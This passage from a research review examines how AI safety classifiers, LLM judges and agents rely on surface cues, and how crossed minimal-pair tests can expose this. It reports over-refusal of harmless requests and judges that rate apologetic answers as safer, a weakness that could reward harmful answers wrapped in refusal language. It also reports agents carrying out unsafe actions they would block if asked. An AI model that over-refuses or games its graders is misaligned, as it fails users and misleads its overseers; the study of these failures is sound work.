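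Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each part of a request influenced the response. Only the model trained on CS-Chain gave clearly more weight to the question than to the background sentence. This weighting helps when the background is just a surface cue, but not when it states the user's intentions.

### Reasons without a refusal

Reasons may help partly because they replace a stock phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each response in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of test requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, using two sets of each kind.

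| Response to harmful training requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 2 and 2 | 39 and 41 |
| Refusal only | 3 and 2 | 48 and 44 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 and 4 | 44 and 46 |
| Varied refusals, then rationale | 2 and 2 | 55 and 55 |
| Rationale only | 2 and 6 | 71 and 60 |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4 and 5 | 80 and 72 |

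Dropping the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal, though the model missed slightly more harmful requests. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" worsened the results almost as much as a refusal statement did, even though it contains nothing about safety. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it sees an alarming word, but a rationale differs from request to request, which encourages the model to use the rest of the request.

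An experiment with keywords supports this explanation. Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to the responses whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88 percent with rationales alone. Its answer rate for questions containing "kill", "drug" and "steal" hardly changed. The requests were the same in both versions, so the refusal statements must have caused the drop. The effect was smaller for some of the other four words, and each test had only 50 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

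This method removes an incentive to use surface cues, but it does not teach a model to predict consequences. Many rationales are only statements that something is illegal and can lead to serious penalties. Still, the most specific rationales produced the fewest false refusals, which suggests that telling a model what is harmful about a request helps. They also produced slightly more harmful answers, up to 8 percent on one test with Mistral.

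### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to classify a request as harmful or not before it writes an answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's method of judging the answer instead, which is meant especially for *dual-use* requests, those with both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. OpenAI's older model o3 could fully answer such a question in one wording and refuse it in another, although both wordings asked for the same information.

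The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response $i$ by

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the response complies with the safety policy and $h_i$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general explanation with safer alternatives $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. Because safety is a matter of degree, a severe violation also costs more than a minor one.

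For requests that might assist wrongdoing, the policy's test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. This test is causal and is close to the definition of outcome risk. It implies a comparison with what the person could do without the answer. The request itself still matters, since the model should decline if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

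Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of one model that differed only in safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the method but also differed from o3 in many other ways. About 9,000 prompts came from real ChatGPT use.

In the controlled comparison, the new method made responses to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less harmful. On biology prompts, automatic graders rated 14.7 percent of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

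Helpfulness increased most for malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and general safety information 2, so adding some advice to a refusal is enough to gain a point.

Human judgments are better evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the new method's responses safe, against 87 percent for refusal training. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30 percent. The method therefore improved helpfulness without an obvious loss of safety, which neither CS-Chain nor the close rewrites achieved on their tests.

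### Later tests of safe completion

Later results show that general answers can still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests. The requests in each set shared a task but differed in intent, which was benign, ambiguous or malicious. They added four paraphrases of each ambiguous request, tested 20 models, and sorted the responses to the ambiguous requests by type. On average, 58 percent of high-level answers and 52 percent of direct answers were unsafe, compared with 19 percent when the model turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it.

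The first two figures show that leaving out the steps is not enough to make an answer safe, since a general explanation can still reveal a useful weak point. They don't mean that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous, because models may choose high-level answers for the riskier requests.

The wording of a request still had a large effect. For 25 percent of the ambiguous requests, a model gave safe responses to some paraphrases and unsafe responses to others. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, scored highest for safe helpfulness, at 0.56 out of 1. When it gave an unsafe response, it could often identify that the answer should have been limited if it was shown the request again. As with the probes, the model seems to have had the relevant knowledge without using it.

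An automatic grader produced these scores, and on ambiguous requests it apparently rated harm about 0.7 points lower than people did on a four-point scale, so the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher. The training method may have the same problem, because its reward comes from a similar kind of grader. If a grader treated refusal language as a sign of safety, as some guard models do, training would reward a model for adding that language to a harmful answer.

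*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's activations so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. This could make refusals more useful, but it would leave in place any surface cues that determine what the model refuses.

### What these methods need

Building minimal pairs requires changing a cause of harm and finding out what happens. Developers can do this easily for household robots in a simulator, where they can seal a jar and run the plan again. Editing an image changes only the picture, so a person or another model has to judge whether the new scene would be dangerous. For text, developers rarely learn what a user did with an answer, so their labels are predictions of the outcome.

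IRM can work without deliberate interventions if the data come from places where the surface cues vary but the causes have the same effects. A developer who doesn't know the cues can't check whether they vary, so such data are hard to recognize. Group DRO avoids this uncertainty by using labels for the cue, but someone has to supply them.

Consequence reasoning and safe completions need a model that predicts harm well, either to write the training examples or to grade the answers. Grading is probably easier, since the grader can see what information the answer contains. A small model can learn from a larger one, as Qwen2.5-7B did, but the strongest models have no better model to learn from. To correct those models' mistakes about consequences, developers need outside evidence, such as experiments, simulations or records of accidents and misuse.

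## Testing whether a system tracks the causes of harm

After changing how a system is trained, developers still have to test whether it responds to the causes of harm, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. In a set of 1,000 test cases, half of them harmful, a surface cue might correctly indicate whether a case is harmful 95 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the cue would then get 950 cases right, while one that uses only the functional property but misreads it in 10 percent of cases would get 900 right. Developers choosing by accuracy would pick the classifier that uses only the cue.

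A *crossed* test has equal numbers of cases in all four combinations of cue and harm. On this test the cue-only classifier scores 50 percent, while the other classifier still scores 90 percent, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the cue. The difference was also present in the original 1,000 cases. Cue and harm disagreed in 50 of them, and the cue-only classifier got all 50 wrong while the other got about 45 right. But 50 cases have little effect on the overall score, and nobody can pick them out without knowing what the cue is.

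*Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of agent-safety benchmarks (2026), points out that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its score. A crossed score is good evidence of what a system relies on, but a poor estimate of how often the system will be right in use, where most cases are matched.

### Building a crossed test

Two examples show how to build such a test. In the first, from *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026), a household robot sees a living room with a scented candle, a coffee table, and curtains beside a windowsill. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set the curtains on fire. In the second, a nightclub manager asks a chatbot how to "kill the lights" during a show, which sounds violent but only means switching them off.

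1. Name the functional property and the cues that might stand in for it. For the candle, the property is whether the flame ends up near the curtains. One possible cue is the curtains' color, since orange fabric can look like fire. For the nightclub, the property is what the manager wants to switch off, and the cue is the word "kill".
2. Make minimal pairs that change one of these at a time. Sending the robot to the windowsill changes the property, while recoloring the curtains changes only the cue. Replacing "lights" with "smoke alarms" changes the property, because a full club might then get no warning of a fire. Replacing "kill" with "switch off" changes only the cue.
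3. Cross the changes, so that each version of the cue appears with each version of the property.
4. Hold out whole mechanisms of harm. A detector that trained on fires should also face electric shocks and falls, just as a protein screener should face unfamiliar families of toxins. New pictures of candles near curtains are not enough.
5. Report missed harms, false alarms and consistency within pairs separately.

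The third step gives four versions of each example.

| | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm unlikely** | Candle on the table, gray curtains; "switch off the lights" | Candle on the table, orange curtains; "kill the lights" |
| **Harm likely** | Candle on the windowsill, gray curtains; "switch off the smoke alarms" | Candle on the windowsill, orange curtains; "kill the smoke alarms" |

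A system is consistent within pairs if it gets both verdicts right when the property changes, which requires the verdict to change, and gives the same verdict when only the cue changes. The table shows percentages for four imaginary systems, assuming the second one's errors are independent. All columns except the first refer to the crossed test.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Crossed accuracy | Missed harms | False alarms | Both right when the property changes | Same verdict when the cue changes |
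|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the property, 90% reliable | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 81 | 82 |
| Always raises the alarm | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The cue-only system and the coin have the same error rates on the crossed test, and only the pairs distinguish them. The system that always raises the alarm is stable when the cue changes, so stability is weak evidence that a system tracks the property unless the system also responds when the property changes.

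*GuardianBench* has 1,512 pairs in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. On average, its 13 main models approved 88.1 percent of the safe instructions but flagged only 30.1 percent of the unsafe ones. They got both verdicts right in 24.1 percent of pairs, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing, because they usually approved both instructions. They evidently had some sensitivity to the hazard, since they gave different verdicts in 30.0 percent of pairs and got four-fifths of those right. Random guessing would give different verdicts in half the pairs and get half of those right. These models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best available.

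### Reading the results

If moving the candle changes the verdict and recoloring the curtains doesn't, the system is probably responding to something connected with the fire risk. If only the color matters, the system has learned a shortcut. If both matter, the sizes of the two effects show how much the color contributes, as in the excavator experiment. If neither matters, the alarm threshold may be too high or too low, so the tester should look at the system's scores as well as its verdicts.

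A system can also pass by using a cue that nobody listed. In the candle test, every unsafe instruction mentions the windowsill and no safe one does, so a model could pass by associating windowsills with fire. Removing the curtains would expose this, since the windowsill would then be a reasonable place for a candle. A model that does well on familiar mechanisms but poorly on held-out ones may also be relying on an unlisted cue.

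Testers can check whether a model relies on a surface cue, without having to guess the cue, by withholding the information needed for a correct answer and seeing whether the model still does well. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on questions about diagrams without showing them the diagrams, and some did about as well as when they could see them. If a model can still tell safe from unsafe instructions when the picture is blank, the model can get the answer from the wording.

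A system with a perfect score may still fail on pairs that weren't tested. If it fails on a share $p$ of all possible pairs, it will pass $n$ independently chosen ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which one fact determines whether an action is safe. If the pairs were independent, passing all 300 would rule out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But they come from 43 families of templates, and if pairs from the same family always pass or fail together, the limit rises to about 7 percent.

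Both limits apply only to situations like the ones in the test. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in over a million ways, and someone trying to get past a filter will look for combinations that nobody tested.

### Edits that change too much

Clean minimal pairs are hard to make. For *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to remove whatever made a picture unsafe. An automatic check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23 percent of the rest, so only about 22 of every 100 edits were kept.

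The surviving pairs were also all edited from unsafe to safe, so the safe picture is always the edited one. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. Making an irrelevant edit to the unsafe pictures as well would break this correlation.

An edit can also change other parts of the picture. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images meant to differ in one small region, but only 14 pairs were identical everywhere else.

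Editing text is easier but has similar problems. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. As a control, they had a model pad claims with phrases meant to add nothing, such as "as is well known". Human readers decided that the padding had changed the meaning of 67 percent of the claims in the first batch, since such phrases do add an assertion. Rewriting the model's instructions three times did not fix this, but a filter with a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11 percent. Supposedly neutral edits therefore need to be checked as carefully as harmful ones.

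### Disputed labels and generated pictures

A clean edit doesn't help if people disagree about which version is dangerous. Two people independently checked 120 of the pairs in *SameFact*, and both accepted 105 of them on all five criteria. The criterion that failed most often was whether the unsafe version was really unsafe, which both accepted for 107 pairs. The smoke-alarm request could cause similar disagreement, because a venue may legitimately switch off detectors while it uses a fog machine, if somebody watches for fire.

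*GuardianBench* removes borderline cases. Experts rated each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any hazard whose two ratings multiplied to less than 9. This probably removed many disputes, but a hazard with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood scores only 5. The test therefore leaves out improbable but fatal accidents, which a safety system should also recognize.

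The test pictures come from an image generator, so the researchers also tried 50 real photographs, each with a safe and an unsafe instruction. Across all 16 models, both verdicts were right for 49 percent of these pairs, compared with about 27 percent for the generated pictures. Models that were more accurate on one set tended to be more accurate on the other (correlation 0.74). Generated pictures may therefore be good enough for ranking models but not for estimating how often they fail. The instructions for the photographs were also written separately, so the difference in pictures may not explain the whole gap.

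### Judges that react to the same cues

When a model answers in free text, another language model often judges whether the answer is safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 such judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. The correct verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. In a more realistic comparison between two models' answers, adding apologies to one model's answers raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

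A judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety is using the same shortcut that guard models learned from refusal language. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's may not reveal this, because if most of the safe answers in the comparison contain an apology, the judge can agree with people just by detecting apologies. The judges that agreed most with people were not reliably the most robust.

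A judge therefore needs its own crossed test. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of the edits that preserved a claim's meaning, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that made the claim broader or stronger. These judges assessed scientific claims rather than harm, so the figures may not carry over, but a safety judge could also be stable under rewording and still miss most changes in meaning.

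High agreement can also mean little when one verdict dominates. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated responses into five languages and checked whether judges' verdicts stayed consistent. On advice in fields such as finance, Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.7 percent of the time. But its agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect, because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. Most judges were more consistent about violence.

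*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study with 6,642 human labels (2026), found that four safety judges often did little better than chance on answers to adversarial requests. That result probably understates their accuracy on answers in general, because people labeled only the answers that another automatic judge had flagged. The labels also measured whether a model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that rated outcome risk could therefore be marked wrong for correctly predicting that an answer was useless.

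Asking a judge for its reasons is not a reliable check either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues without mentioning them. Where possible, asking the tested model for a fixed verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", is safer than asking for free text because it needs no judge.

### Training on the test

A good score means less once a model has trained on similar items. After training on 2,418 examples from *GuardianBench*, a small Qwen model got both verdicts right in 90.8 percent of the test pairs, up from 27.7 percent. Each picture appears with both labels, so a model can't get the answers from the pictures alone, but it might get them from the instructions. Three models that saw only the text rated nearly all the instructions harmless, so the unsafe ones don't sound dangerous, but a model trained on thousands of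 examples could still learn how their wording differs from that of the safe ones. Testing the trained model without the pictures, or on one of the benchmark's 14 hazard categories after leaving that category out of training, would show whether it learned more than these differences in wording.

Generating new test items from rules makes memorization harder. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) does this for a question about how the parts of an image connect. The question never changes, so its wording can't provide a clue to the answer, and the number of possible images grows exponentially with their size. A household simulator could generate new hazards similarly, although a model might still learn the simulator's regularities.

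### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that judges the candle on the windowsill safe may have missed the curtains, may not have learned that a flame can ignite them, or may have had both pieces of information and failed to combine them. Its explanation won't establish which of these happened. In *GuardianBench*, the explanations for 78 percent of missed hazards left out the crucial part of the scene, but a model can detect something and still leave it out of its explanation.

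A better method is to ask for each piece in a separate conversation, so that one question doesn't suggest the answer to the next.

| Reports the curtains when asked | Says a flame can ignite curtains | Calls the action unsafe | Declines to act | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No | Didn't detect the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | No | Lacks the causal fact |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Didn't combine the two |
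| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Didn't act on its judgment |

A robot can seem cautious when it is only incompetent, so *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and hazardous tasks that need the same skill, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A robot that puts it on the tray but not on the stove has distinguished the two tasks, whereas one that does neither may just be unable to move the power bank.

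*SameFact* directly compares the last two columns of the table. For example, an agent may be about to upload a file, and a policy either permits or forbids the transfer. *SameFact* asks models to judge the action, to choose between taking it and stopping, or to continue with the task. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model blocked or declined the action when the fact made it unsafe.

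| | Judges the action | Takes it or stops | Continues freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM blocked 59.4 percent of the unsafe actions when asked to judge them, but took 98.3 percent of them when it continued freely. So in at least 57 percent of cases, it took an action that it would have blocked if asked. It failed to block the other 40.6 percent even when asked, so it failed both to judge some actions correctly and to act on some of its correct judgments. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint made all six models 8 to 29 points more sensitive to the fact, so some of the gap between judgment and action may arise because nothing in the ordinary task brings up safety.

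Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, used a similar control with written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the urgent one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in only 8 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reported the finding under the open question, so inability does not explain the omissions. Some of them result from the narrow request, but a doctor would still want to know about the urgent finding. In 24 further cases, a separate model given an open question caught every finding that the first had left out.

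Correct decisions need the same scrutiny. *EviSafe* asked 11 vision-language models to respond normally and, separately, to report the evidence that mattered. In 29.8 percent of the results, the decision was right but the reported evidence was incomplete or wrong. Both were right in only 9.8 percent. When only the decision was right, the model may have guessed, reacted to a surface cue, or used the right evidence but reported it badly.

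### What internal evidence adds

Behavior shows that an edit changed the verdict, but not which part of the edit was responsible. This matters when, as in 46 of the 60 image pairs described above, the picture also changed where it shouldn't have. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one input to another. They ran a model on the safe and unsafe versions, then copied only the activations for the intended region from the safe run into the unsafe one. If $P$ is the probability the model gives to "safe", the share of the difference that the copy restores is

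$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 for the safe version, 0.2 for the unsafe version and 0.76 after patching, then $R = 0.8$, so most of the change in verdict can pass through that region. The separation isn't perfect, because the part of the model that processes images can spread information from elsewhere into the region.

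In all three models tested, copying the state at the changed word or region affected the verdict in earlier layers, while copying the state at the last input token affected it in later layers. This suggests that the models first process the local evidence and then carry a verdict forward. The analysis covers only pairs the models judged correctly, so it doesn't show where their errors arise.

The researchers also trained a simple readout on the state at the last token. It predicted the model's verdicts, including mistaken ones, better than it predicted the correct labels. A readout of "danger" at that point is therefore a poor test of whether a model has information it fails to use. A probe for the causal fact, such as the distance between the flame and the curtains, would be more informative, as Zhou's distance probe was for the excavator scenes.
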